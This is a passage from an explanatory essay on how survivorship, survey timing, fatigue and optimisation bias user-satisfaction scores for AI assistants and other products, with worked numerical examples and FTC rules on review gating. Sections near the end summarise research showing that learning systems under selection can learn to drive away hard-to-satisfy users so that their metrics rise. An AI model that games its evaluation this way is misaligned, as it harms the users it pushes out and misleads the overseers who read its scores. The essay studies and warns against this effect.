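To separate the explanations, Anthropic would need the records of everyone who signed up in a given month, including the conversations of people who later left. If survivorship explains the gap, people who stayed already succeeded more often in their first weeks than people who later left. If the traits of early adopters explain it, people who joined in early 2025, including those who later left, succeeded more often in their first weeks than everyone who joined a year later. If people learn, the same person's success rate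 rises with experience.

Claude improved over this period, so a user's success rate could rise even if their prompting did not improve. Running people's old and new prompts through the same model would help separate better prompting from better models. Users may also quit after a run of failures. A trend calculated only from those who stayed would then rise too steeply, because its later months would exclude people whose results were getting worse. A randomized experiment could test learning more directly by offering prompting lessons to half of all new users and comparing the two halves, including everyone who left.

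In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI writes that groups of users who signed up at the same time become more active, which it attributes to better models and to people discovering new uses. If the average excludes people who have stopped using ChatGPT, it can also rise because light users leave. Suppose half of 100 new users send two messages a day and half send ten. If all the light users leave, the average per remaining user rises from 6 messages a day to 10, while the group's total falls from 600 to 500.

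### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated satisfaction without a survey. According to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, they sampled one user message from each of 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. They inferred from the user's next message in the conversation whether the interaction was good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

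This method includes many people who would never answer a survey, but it depends on the user writing again. Someone who closes the window after a useless answer leaves no message showing dissatisfaction, so the interaction is not counted as bad, whether researchers label it unknown or drop it. Perfect answers are also left out of the count of good interactions when the user leaves without writing again. The ratio therefore depends on both how good the answers are and how often people write a revealing message after each kind of answer.

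Small changes in that habit could account for the whole improvement. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good and 200 are bad. If 30% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones lead to a revealing message, researchers count 240 good interactions and 80 bad ones, a ratio of three to one. If people then give up sooner, so that only 30% of bad answers lead to such a message, researchers count 60 bad interactions and the ratio rises to four to one, even though the answers are no better. ChatGPT did get better models over this period, so some real improvement is likely, but researchers can't tell how much from the ratio.

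The differences between topics may have a similar cause. Solveo reports a ratio of more than 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. Like the developers at Google, people have more reason to write again when code fails than when it works, whereas someone talking about their feelings is likely to continue whether or not the answer helped. This habit would lower the ratio for technical help even if technical answers were just as good, though they may well be worse.

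Users may also stay silent because they have not noticed a problem. *WaLLM* examines how people reacted to unacceptable answers, counting a correction, a rephrased question or a request for a new response as a sign of doubt. It considers the possibility that people who showed no doubt were only trying out the system and not reading closely. Such users might return happily or leave for unrelated reasons, so it would be wrong to count every silent exit after a bad answer as a complaint.

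Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and accounts that were deactivated or banned, so the ChatGPT data omit complaints from users who later closed their accounts. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the same exclusions for its public usage statistics. The exclusions probably didn't create the upward trend. People who wrote in 2024 had more time to close their accounts before the researchers drew their sample, so the exclusions should have removed more complaints from the early months and made the improvement look smaller.

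The labels are also hard to assign. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the method, points out that the researchers checked their classifiers against human judgments on only 149 conversations. The human judges agreed with one another on the quality of an interaction barely more often than chance. Their kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.13, compared with 0.46 for the topic of a conversation. So even when a user writes again, the next message is often weak evidence of what they thought.

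### When satisfied people leave and unhappy people stay

In version A, people leave mostly because they dislike the product. Attrition raises the score if endorsers are more likely than non-endorsers to stay, and lowers it if they are less likely to. The table compares version A with three other invented products. Each starts with 10,000 users, 6,000 of whom would endorse their use of it.

| Product | Endorsers who stay | Others who stay | Share endorsing among stayers |
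|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5,400 | 2,000 | 73.0% |
| Solves a one-time problem | 2,400 | 2,000 | 54.5% |
| Creates a habit that people regret | 4,200 | 3,350 | 55.6% |
| Partly required by employers | 3,600 | 3,100 | 53.7% |

Some users leave because the product has solved their problem. People who use an assistant to apply for a visa stop needing it once the visa arrives, while those whose applications are stuck have to keep coming back. In the table, 60% of endorsers leave such a product, compared with 50% of other users. Because the users who leave are more satisfied than those who stay (64.3% of them would endorse their use), the score would be 5.5 points too low even if everyone who stayed answered. Judging the assistant by retention would also underrate it, because each user who left after getting a visa would count as a loss.

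Usage logs rarely show why a user left. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) examines about 70,000 customer support conversations, of which customers rated only 5.55%. The most common tone was neutral, found in 28,276 conversations. Some of these customers were satisfied, and their ratings averaged 4.3. Others were dissatisfied because of a problem, such as being unable to get into their account. Their ratings averaged 3.3, and 46% were low. Both groups sounded equally calm, so a manager who looked only at tone could not tell customers who were fine from those who were giving up.

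Cigarettes are a well-known example of a product that people keep using while wishing they had never started. In *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, Fong, Hammond and colleagues (2004) asked smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia whether they would start smoking if they could live their lives again. About 90% said they would not. This is close to an endorsement question, and the result shows that continued use should not be treated as approval. But the survey also had a survivorship problem, in the opposite direction from version A's. It left out people who smoked for a few months and quit easily, and they may have less to regret.

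AI products might create milder versions of this pattern. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's liking for relationship-seeking models faded while their wish for AI companionship grew. Suppose that 3,000 of the 4,000 non-endorsers in the table use the product out of a habit they can't break, and that 95% of them still use it after 90 days. Half of the other 1,000 non-endorsers stay, as do 70% of the endorsers, who don't have this habit. The score among the remaining users is then 55.6%, which is 4.4 points too low.

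The direction of the bias can change with time, because people break habits. Suppose that after a year only 900 of the habitual users remain, with 200 of the other non-endorsers and 3,000 of the endorsers. The score is then 73.2%. It has risen by almost 18 points because people who regretted their use managed to quit, but the company might credit its latest improvements.

Workers can't abandon an assistant they dislike if their employer requires them to use it. When everyone has to stay, attrition causes no bias, except through people who change jobs. The problem appears when a product has both required and voluntary users. In the table, 6,000 people chose the product themselves, and 80% of them would endorse it. Another 4,000 have to use it for work, and only 30% of them would endorse it. After 90 days, all the required users remain, but half of the voluntary endorsers and three quarters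 of the voluntary non-endorsers have left.

Among voluntary users, attrition works as it does in version A and raises the share of endorsers from 80% to 88.9%. Among required users the share stays at 30%, but they now make up 60% of all users instead of 40%, so the combined score falls from 60% to 53.7%. A company that reported the two groups separately would get the right figure for required users and too high a figure for voluntary users. If it reported only the combined score, it might conclude that the product was disappointing people, although nobody's opinion had changed and the bias among voluntary users was still in the product's favour.

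## Choosing whom to ask, when and how often

In version A the company asks all 7,400 people who stayed, so its choice of whom to ask adds no bias. An in-product survey usually reaches only some users, and a software rule determines who is asked and when. That rule can bias the score even if everyone who sees the question answers it.

### Counting visits instead of people

Suppose a product has 400 users, and the company shows an endorsement question on a random 5% of visits. One hundred users visit 30 times a month, and 80% of them would endorse the product. The other 300 visit twice a month, and 40% of them would endorse it. In total, 200 of the 400 users, or 50%, would endorse the product. But the frequent users make 3,000 of the 3,600 monthly visits, so they see about five out of every six prompts. If people answer every prompt, 73.3% of the answers will be favourable on average, because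 endorsers make 2,640 of the 3,600 visits.

A developer who wants a fair sample of users may well introduce this bias unintentionally by picking visits at random. That overrepresents frequent users, who like this product more than occasional users do. If people use a product out of a habit they regret, the bias could run the other way, since those who regret it most might make most of the visits.

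Sampling visits works for questions about visits, such as Claude Code's question about "this session". Such a survey can estimate the share of sessions that go well, but a company would be wrong to report the result as the share of satisfied users. Anthropic notes that the prompt doesn't appear for anyone who has turned on a "do not track" setting, so the survey misses people who guard their privacy, whatever they think of Claude.

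### Sampling people by the week

Google samples users rather than visits, to avoid counting frequent visitors repeatedly. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) describes the company's Happiness Tracking Surveys, which it began developing in 2006 and later used across dozens of products. The main question is "Overall, how satisfied or dissatisfied are you with [product]?", with seven possible answers. Google randomly divides all of a product's users into weekly buckets and invites people from that week's bucket when they use the product. Someone who visits once that week has a similar chance of seeing the invitation to someone who visits every day. After people see an invitation, Google doesn't invite them again for 12 weeks, so it can invite at most about 8% of users in any week.

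Müller and Sedley chose the neutral invitation "Help us improve [product]" to attract more than the people who want to vent or praise. By contrast, they say, feedback forms that are always open mostly attract people who are having a problem at that moment. They also avoid pop-ups that block the page until the user responds, because these often upset people.

People can still be surveyed only if they visit during the survey week. If the 400 users in the example spread their visits randomly over a four-week month, practically all the frequent users will appear in a given week, but only 44% of the occasional users will. A survey that reached everyone who visited that week would include 100 frequent users and about 131 occasional ones, and its score would be 57.3%. This is much closer than 73.3% to the true 50%, but it describes that week's visitors, not all users. Google mainly wants to track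 changes over time, and a steady bias does less harm to that.

A newer Anthropic tool, currently in beta, lets an organization's administrators survey their own staff inside Claude. According to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, a card appears after a reply in chat or between tasks in Cowork. Each user sees a given survey once, and dismissing the card declines it. Frequent users therefore get no more chances to answer than occasional ones, though staff who don't use Claude between the survey's start and end dates get none.

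The tool's default questions would not produce an endorsement score. One asks for the most valuable thing the person has done with Claude recently, and another asks for a way of using it that a teammate should copy. A worker who regrets using Claude has little to write in answer to either, and may dismiss the card. Administrators can change the questions, but the exported results include each respondent's email address. As on eBay, people may keep quiet if they can be identified, especially if their employer has just paid for the product they would be criticizing.

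### Asking the people who answer least

Response-propensity targeting means using predictions of who will answer, or how they will answer, to decide whom to ask and when. Statisticians use it to make samples more representative, a practice called adaptive survey design. They use traits recorded for everyone in the sample, such as country, length of membership or frequency of use, to estimate how likely each person is to answer. They then put less effort into groups that already answer often and more into groups that answer too rarely, for example by sending them extra reminders, a shorter questionnaire or a small payment.

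Barry Schouten, Fannie Cobben and Jelke Bethlehem proposed a measure of how evenly people respond, the R-indicator, in 2009:

R = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of response propensities

If everyone is equally likely to answer, the standard deviation is 0 and R is 1. If half the people are certain to answer and the other half are certain not to, the standard deviation is 0.5, its maximum, and R is 0.

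Suppose the company in the example emails all 400 users instead of waiting for visits. At first, 20% of the frequent users answer, but only 5% of the occasional users do. The company then sends reminders to the occasional users until 20% of them have answered too.

| Situation | Response rate | R by frequency of use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reminders | 8.75% | 0.87 | 62.9% |
| After the reminders | 20% | 1.00 | 50.0% |
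| After the reminders, if endorsers answer twice as often as others | 20% | 1.00 | 65.1% |

In the first two rows, endorsers and non-endorsers with the same frequency of use are equally likely to answer, and the reminders remove the bias. In the last row, endorsers in each group answer twice as often as non-endorsers. R is still a perfect 1.00, because the company calculates it from frequency of use, but the score is 15 points too high. Adaptive design can balance a sample only on traits the company has recorded. To learn about nonrespondents, the company would have to follow up with some of them more persistently.

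R can also be reassuringly high just because few people answer. Among version A's stayers, propensities are 0.10 for endorsers and 0.05 for the others, so their standard deviation is only 0.022 and R is 0.96. Yet nonresponse adds 11.4 points to the score. If both groups answered twice as often, R would fall to 0.91 and the bias would stay the same. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean propensity corrects for this. In version A the result is 0.257, and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the judgments (0.444) gives 0.114, or 11.4 points. This is the largest bias that propensities with this spread could cause, and version A has the full amount because only users' judgments affect whether they answer.

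### Asking the people most likely to praise

A company can use the same predictions for the opposite purpose, asking people only when they are likely to be pleased. It doesn't need a sophisticated model to do this. Bertram and colleagues note that software can ask for feedback when a user completes a task. People for whom the product rarely works will then rarely see the question.

Suppose the company behind version A surveys only stayers who complete a task during the survey period. If 95% of the endorsers and 60% of the non-endorsers do so, it asks 5,130 endorsers and 1,200 others. At the usual response rates, 513 and 60 of them reply, and the score rises from 84.4% to 89.5%. The response rate also rises, from 8.65% to 9.1%, so the company can't detect the problem by checking the response rate, the usual test of a survey's quality. A recent success may also put people in a good mood, so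 that they answer more favourably than they would an hour later. This would inflate the score further without changing who answers.

A prompt can also come too early for people to know what they think. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the review platform Sitejabber over ratings collected this early. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* explains that the platform surveyed shoppers at the point of purchase about their shopping experience "so far". It then displayed the answers as product reviews and counted them in star ratings, although they mainly described shopping on the website. Similarly, an assistant that asks for a rating at the end of someone's first session collects an accurate first impression, but this tells the company little about whether the person will later regret using the assistant.

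Staff can also choose respondents. For business products with few replies, Bertram and colleagues suggest an email campaign run by an account manager who knows the customer personally. This may well get replies from people who ignore pop-ups. But an account manager who picks the recipients has an incentive to start with the friendliest ones, and customers may find it awkward to criticize a product to someone they know.

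In "review gating", a business asks customers privately what they think and then invites only the satisfied ones to post a public review. If version A's company did this with its 640 replies, it would invite only the 540 satisfied customers, and the public rating could be close to perfect. Karaman's hotel group avoided this by choosing at random which surveyed guests to invite.

Car dealers are known for coaching customers on satisfaction surveys. Manufacturers often tie dealers' bonuses to the results, so a salesperson may tell the buyer that anything below the top mark counts as a failure. This mainly changes people's answers, but it can also change who answers. A buyer who liked the salesperson but was only fairly satisfied might skip the survey to avoid costing them money.

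### What US rules forbid

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. It defines a consumer review as an evaluation that a customer submits and that appears on a website or platform for such evaluations. A private endorsement survey therefore seems to fall outside the rule's provisions on reviews, which the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) includes in full. For public reviews, the rule forbids businesses to offer a reward only for positive reviews or only for negative ones. A business also may not claim that its website shows most or all of the reviews it received if it has withheld some for being unfavourable. Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

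The rule does not specifically forbid a business from asking only customers it believes are happy for reviews. FTC staff confirm this in published answers to businesses, but add that the practice could violate the FTC Act, an older and broader law against unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which interpret that law, include an example of review gating, which may be unlawful if the posted reviews are "substantially more positive" than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent buyers is acceptable, even if the business says it hopes for positive reviews.

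In July 2025 the FTC applied this reasoning to NextMed, a telemedicine company that sold weight-loss programs. DLA Piper's *Accentuate the positive, don't eliminate the negative* (2025) says this was apparently the first complaint in which the FTC alleged that selectively seeking reviews from satisfied customers can violate the FTC Act. The FTC also accused NextMed of paying customers to remove or change honest negative reviews, and of disputing negative reviews on Trustpilot without good reason. The conduct dated from 2022, before the rule existed. The FTC has since approved a final order settling the case, but this doesn't show how a court would have ruled. DLA Piper says the limits are unclear, since the FTC is unlikely to sue a food truck owner for asking only a favourite customer to write a review.

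NADA, the US car dealers' association, gives its members stricter advice than the FTC staff's answer. It warns that a dealer who seeks positive reviews by asking only customers it believes to be happy could violate the rule itself, because the rule's exemption for "generalized solicitations" would not apply. But that exemption protects a business when a review turns out to be false or to come from an undisclosed insider, so losing it would not make an honest review by an ordinary customer unlawful. The advice is still prudent, given the FTC Act and the FTC's continuing interest in reviews. LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports a complaint under the rule against Premium Home Service and a settlement with TruHeight.

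A company that advertises its survey results takes on further obligations. One example in the FTC's guides is a cake mix advertisement reporting a poll in which most users believed their families couldn't tell the mix from home baking. According to the guides, the advertisement presents this result as typical of what ordinary consumers can expect.

Another example in the guides deals with survivorship bias. An advertisement for a diet program truthfully discloses that people who stick with it for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start last that long. The FTC considers the disclosure inadequate because it doesn't tell people what typically happens to those who start. By the same reasoning, a company should not advertise that 84.4% of people who try version A endorse it. However, the example concerns weight loss, and it is less certain how the FTC would treat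 a claim about opinions.

None of these provisions covers a company that keeps its survey private and uses it to choose between product versions. The company could survey users only after successes and select the version with the highest score, and no customer would read a misleading review because the company publishes nothing.

### How automated timing can become selective

An automated system can start asking selectively even if its designers never tell it to seek praise. Suppose a company wants more replies and fewer annoyed users, so it lets software learn when to show the question. The software, which has no access to the answers themselves, tries different moments, records how often people reply at each, and uses those with higher response rates more often.

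Suppose a company starts by sending 2,000 prompts, half after a completed task and half after an abandoned one. After a completed task, 12% of people answer, and 85% of their answers are favourable. After an abandoned task, only 6% answer because people are busy looking for another solution, and 55% of their answers are favourable. The company receives 180 replies, 75.0% of them favourable, and reports that percentage as its score.

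Because completed tasks bring twice as many replies, the software gradually shifts its prompts towards them. Once it places 1,900 of the 2,000 prompts there, the company receives 234 replies. The response rate has risen from 9.0% to 11.7%, and the score from 75.0% to 84.2%. The whole increase in the score is a composition effect, since neither the product nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. The company may not notice anything wrong, because the response rate rose as it wanted.

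The software can also select people as well as moments. If it predicts that certain users will never answer, it will stop asking them. This spares them some irritation and improves the response rate, but the company then stops seeking the opinions it knows least about. An adaptive design would use the same prediction to decide whom to try harder to reach.

These figures are invented, but companies do adjust their surveys to get more replies. Google added smiley faces to the answer scale of its Happiness Tracking Surveys so that more people would notice the survey and respond. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley* examined, among other things, how users interpret the faces, because a picture can change how people understand a question. A change that attracts more people may also attract different people, so the company needs to check both who responds and how they interpret the question.

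A simple safeguard is to exempt some prompts from the optimization. If the software sends a tenth of its prompts to randomly chosen users at random moments, the company can compare the score from those prompts with the main score from the optimized ones. A growing gap would show that the timing rule, rather than the product, was raising the main score. The random prompts will get fewer replies, so anyone who judges the system by its response rate will be tempted to remove them.

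### Survey fatigue

Survey fatigue is when people become less willing to answer, or answer less carefully, as requests and questions pile up. A company can see refusals in its response rate, but not careless answers, because they still count as responses. Suppose a fifth of version A's 640 respondents click without reading the question. If they choose at random between endorsing and not endorsing, the score falls from 84.4% to 77.5%. If they all pick the most favourable option, it rises to 87.5%.

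Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) measured refusal and carelessness separately in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*. They told people that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they put its blocks of questions in random order. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished. Questions placed later in the questionnaire also got faster, shorter and more uniform answers. Because the order was random, this decline in care must have come from the questions' position, not from later questions being duller or harder.

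In *Exhaustive or exhausting?* (2023), Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues randomized the order of questions in face-to-face surveys that lasted two to three hours. People were 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question when it came an hour later in the survey. Few product surveys take a tenth of that time, and length is a smaller problem for a one-click rating than for a questionnaire.

Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer (2004), in *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue*, found that giving students several surveys in one academic year can significantly reduce response to the later ones. The number of requests matters more for short prompts, because an app can ask for a rating every week, whereas a student may receive a handful of surveys a year.

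Wording can limit careless answers. Google requires an answer only to the satisfaction question. When Müller and Sedley labelled the open-ended questions "(Optional)", about as many people answered them as before, and the answers were better. The label also discourages people from typing random letters to get to the next page. Between 40% and 60% of respondents answer these questions.

How a company distributes its survey requests affects which users tire of them first. With the visit-based prompt described earlier, a frequent user sees 18 prompts a year on average and an occasional user about one. The frequent users, who like the product most, will probably tire first. If their response rate halves while occasional users answer as before, the score falls from 73.3% to 68.6%. The company might conclude that the product is getting worse, although the new score is more accurate.

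If everyone receives the same number of requests, people who care little about the product have the least reason to keep answering. If they are also less likely to endorse it, the score will rise as they stop responding. The most cooperative users can tire too, because companies tend to ask them for more. For example, after someone rates a session in Anthropic's Claude Code, a second prompt may ask for permission to look at the transcript. Users can permanently stop this request by choosing "Don't ask again".

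### The cost of asking less often

Limits on repeat invitations protect users from fatigue, but they leave the company with fewer replies. Under a limit like Google's, the company behind version A could invite about 592 of its 7,400 remaining users in a week. At a response rate of 8.65%, it would receive 51 replies, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Müller and Sedley often aim for 400 or 1,000 replies in the period they are studying. To get 400 in one week at this response rate, a product would need about 58,000 users. The company could combine 12 weeks of replies, but by then it might have changed the product several times.

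Limiting how often each person can be surveyed also makes it harder to see people change their minds. Someone who rates an assistant highly in their second week, begins to regret using it in the eighth and leaves in the eleventh will appear in the data only as an endorser. If each person can see a survey only once, anyone who dismisses it because they are busy loses their only chance to answer.

When prompts are triggered by visits, limiting how often each user can see one can make the score fall even when opinions are stable. Suppose again that there are 400 users and the prompt appears on 5% of visits, but that everyone who sees it answers and then can't see it again for three months.

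| Month | Frequent users asked | Occasional users asked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 29 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 17 | 26 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 45.3% |

Most of the frequent users see the prompt in the first month and then become ineligible, so mainly occasional users answer in the second and third. The frequent users become eligible again in the fourth month, and the score returns to about 69%. If a company released a new version at the start of that month, its score would rise by more than 20 points for reasons unrelated to the release. Google's random buckets prevent this cycle because each week's invitations go to a similar mix of frequent and occasional users.

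## How optimizing the score changes who answers

A new version of a product can change who answers its survey, even if the survey stays the same. The update can drive some users away, keep others longer, or make people more or less willing to reply. A short formula separates these effects on the score from real changes in what users think.

### Changes of mind and changes of audience

Let y be a user's judgment, again counted as 1 for an endorsement and 0 otherwise, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the chance that this user stays, gets the question and answers it. In version A, ρ is 0.09 for endorsers and 0.025 for the others. If E stands for the average over all starters, the score M is

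M = E[yρ] ÷ E[ρ]

The score is the share of starters who reply favourably divided by the share who reply at all. In version A, this is 0.054 / 0.064, or 84.4%.

Now suppose the company alters the product slightly, so that y changes by y′ and ρ by ρ′. (For small changes to make sense, y has to be the probability that a user would endorse the product.) By the quotient rule of calculus, the score changes by

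M′ = (E[ρy′] + E[yρ′]) ÷ E[ρ] − E[yρ] × E[ρ′] ÷ E[ρ]²

Since E[yρ] ÷ E[ρ] is just M, the last part equals M × E[ρ′] ÷ E[ρ]. Putting everything that contains ρ′ together gives

M′ = E[ρy′] ÷ E[ρ] + E[(y − M)ρ′] ÷ E[ρ]

The first term covers changes of mind, each weighted by the user's chance of answering. In version A, an endorser who stops endorsing the product moves the score 3.6 times as much as a non-endorser who starts. Someone with no chance of answering doesn't count, however much the product helps or harms them.

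The second term is the composition effect. For anyone less favourable than the average respondent, y − M is negative, so the score rises when such people become less likely to answer. If the average on a seven-point scale is 6, the score rises even when a fairly satisfied user who would give a 5 no longer answers.

If 45% of version A's non-endorsers stay instead of 50%, the company loses another 200 of them. Their ρ falls from 0.025 to 0.0225, and the second term is 0.4 × (0 − 0.844) × (−0.0025) ÷ 0.064, or 1.3 points. Counting replies directly gives the same increase, from 84.4% favourable to 85.7% (540 of 630). To reach 85.7% by improving the product, the company would have to turn 250 non-endorsers into endorsers who stay and answer at the same rates as other endorsers. Losing about 75 non-endorsers would add half a point, as much as Facebook's 2018 feed overhaul added to its share of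 highly satisfied users.

### Version B

Suppose the company tests two successors to version A. Version B gives longer, more technical answers. It loses 500 endorsers, and non-endorsers quit much sooner, so only 20% of them stay. Version C is a real improvement that gains 400 endorsers, and each group stays at the same rate as under version A. In all three versions, 90% of endorsers stay, and 10% of the remaining endorsers and 5% of the remaining non-endorsers answer the survey.

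| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starters who would endorse | 6,000 | 5,500 | 6,400 |
| Starters who would not | 4,000 | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| Endorsers who stay | 5,400 | 4,950 | 5,760 |
| Others who stay | 2,000 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Favourable replies | 540 | 495 | 576 |
| Other replies | 100 | 45 | 90 |
| Score | 84.4% | 91.7% | 86.5% |
| True endorsement among starters | 60% | 55% | 64% |

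A company that chooses by score will launch version B, which is the worst of the three for the people who try it. The gap between the score and the true value grows from 24.4 to 36.7 points.

The formula shows where B's extra 7.3 points come from. If the 500 lost endorsers changed their minds but stayed and answered at the same rates as before, 495 of 640 replies would be favourable and the score would fall by 7.0 points, to 77.3%. If the non-endorsers then left at version B's rate, there would be 100 fewer unfavourable replies and the score would rise by 14.3 points. Because these changes are large, the split depends on the order. If the same people leave first and the 500 change their minds afterwards, the composition effect is 8.2 points and the changes of mind lower the score by only 0.9, since few of the 500 are left to answer. In either order, users' judgments lower the score and the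 composition effect raises it by more.

A team can raise its score by driving away unhappy users without intending to. It may design version B because it believes people prefer detailed answers, then take a higher score as confirmation. If the team tests twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a version that drives away critics whenever losing them raises the score more than the real improvements in the other versions do.

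### Incentives that stay hidden until someone selects

Learning algorithms can exploit the same effect. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by learning to predict its readers better, or by losing the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when an algorithm will learn the second method.

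In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the algorithm's results. It is revealed if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. An algorithm may not act on even a revealed incentive, for example because it can't learn which articles drive people away.

A recommender that learns from one click at a time is not rewarded for who visits next month, so its incentive to change its readership is usually hidden. Krueger and colleagues found that a second layer of selection can reveal this incentive. They used population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A company does something similar when it runs repeated A/B tests and builds on the winners.

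In one of their simple tests, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more now but a full point less in the next round. The training rewards only the current round, so the learner should defect, and learners without the second layer of selection nearly always did. When the second layer used large populations and frequent selection, learners often cooperated instead, giving up reward now to improve their next round. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without a second layer, though only from a particular starting point.

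Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of readers and ten types of articles. Readers who see an interesting article at the top of the page become more loyal and visit more often. Seeing an article also increases their interest in its topic. The recommender, a small neural network, learns only to predict clicks. They ran 20 learners in each of 20 trials, with and without population-based training, and selected for accuracy every ten steps.

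Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the readership faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those under selection had changed the readership more when accuracy exceeded 60%, but less when it was lower. This suggests that a recommender must be fairly good at its task before it can benefit from changing its users. After a few hundred steps, the readership usually consisted of a single type.

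The simulation builds in some shift of this kind whatever the recommender does, so the finding is only that selection adds to it. The result also holds only if readers start out roughly evenly mixed and the readership changes faster than readers' interests do.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the simulated world at every step, so that any benefit from changing the users goes to a competing learner. It worked well in the simple tests. On the news site it did not appreciably change the shift, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. They think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies grow different over time, so what works best in one may not work in another.

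An endorsement score has the same two layers. Version B shows that the incentive to lose unhappy users is present. It probably stays hidden while a chat model learns from ratings of single replies, because the model gets no credit for a user's absence three months later. If the company then compares finished models by their 90-day scores, the comparison can reveal the incentive, because those scores already reflect who has left. An engineer who examined only the training process would find no problem there.

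### When the people who remain supply the data

Version B has its effect once, when the company launches it, but the effect can compound if the company builds the next version using data from the users who remain. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning about a population from steering it, and a platform that retrains on its own users does both.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this for a product with several groups of users, such as native and non-native speakers who use the same speech recognizer. Each group follows a simple rule:

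users next round = users now × share retained + new users

The more errors a group experiences, the smaller the share of its users who stay. Training for the lowest average error favours the larger group, because it supplies more of the data. The smaller group then gets more errors, loses more users and supplies even less data for the next round. In one simulation, two groups of equal size started with similarly high accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one slightly smaller, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from it.

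A company that watches only its average may see the loss of badly served users as progress. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that overall accuracy can improve as the badly served group shrinks, because that group counts for less of the average. Suppose a recognizer gets 95% of one group's requests right and 80% of the other's. With equal groups, its accuracy is 87.5%. If the first group becomes five times as large as the second, overall accuracy rises to 90.8% even if accuracy for the second group has dropped to 70%.

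Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, proved that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling, provided that a group's treatment improves as it grows and worsens as it shrinks. This condition holds for many common ways of training. Some standard fairness rules don't prevent the decline. For instance, requiring that both groups receive favourable decisions equally often will not retain people who leave because of errors. Equalizing the groups' error rates does stabilize their shares in that case, so a company has to know why people leave before it can choose a rule that keeps them.

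Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group each user belongs to. Their method ignores users whose errors fall below a threshold and gives extra weight to the largest errors, which protects any badly served group above a chosen minimum size. They tested it on autocomplete systems built from tweets in African-American English and standard American English. Each crowd worker retyped ten tweets using one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

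From these 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated that the method would raise median satisfaction among users of African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slight losses for the other group. But "retention" here means that workers said they intended to stay, and they were typing assigned tweets rather than their own. The gradual loss of users happened only in a simulation based on the workers' answers.

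In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) model users who stay after a correct prediction but almost always leave, and stop supplying data, after a wrong one. They object that a standard that only compares groups with each other would accept a product that lost all its users, as long as every group left at the same rate. They instead use the share of each group's members who take part, counting those who have left in the denominator. In their simulations, models that planned for future participation did better than models that optimized one round at a time.

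None of these studies observed real users leaving a real product. They show that the feedback loop follows from plausible assumptions, but not how strong it is in practice.

### Training centres and schools

Public bodies have been working towards scores for longer, and their staff have often improved them by changing who is counted. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, training centres could win awards based partly on the share of trainees who had jobs when the centre officially recorded them as finished. A centre could do this at any time up to 90 days after the training ended. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how centres used this freedom.

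The centres tended to record employed trainees at once but delay recording unemployed ones until they found work or the 90 days ran out. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, according to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

At the end of the year, centres could also decide which unemployed trainees to count now and which to leave for the following year. A centre well above its target could count them all. A centre with a 60% target and 620 of 1,000 recorded trainees in work could add only 33 unemployed people and still meet the target, so it would leave the rest for the following year. A centre that had already missed its target did best to count everyone now, so that none of them would lower the next year's score. Courty and Marschke found patterns that fit this strategy.

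Trainees' earnings rose less at centres that shifted dates more. Shifting dates alone would not have left trainees worse off, and a careful reader could have discounted the results. But centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, when the programme year ended, and people who trained in June benefited less.

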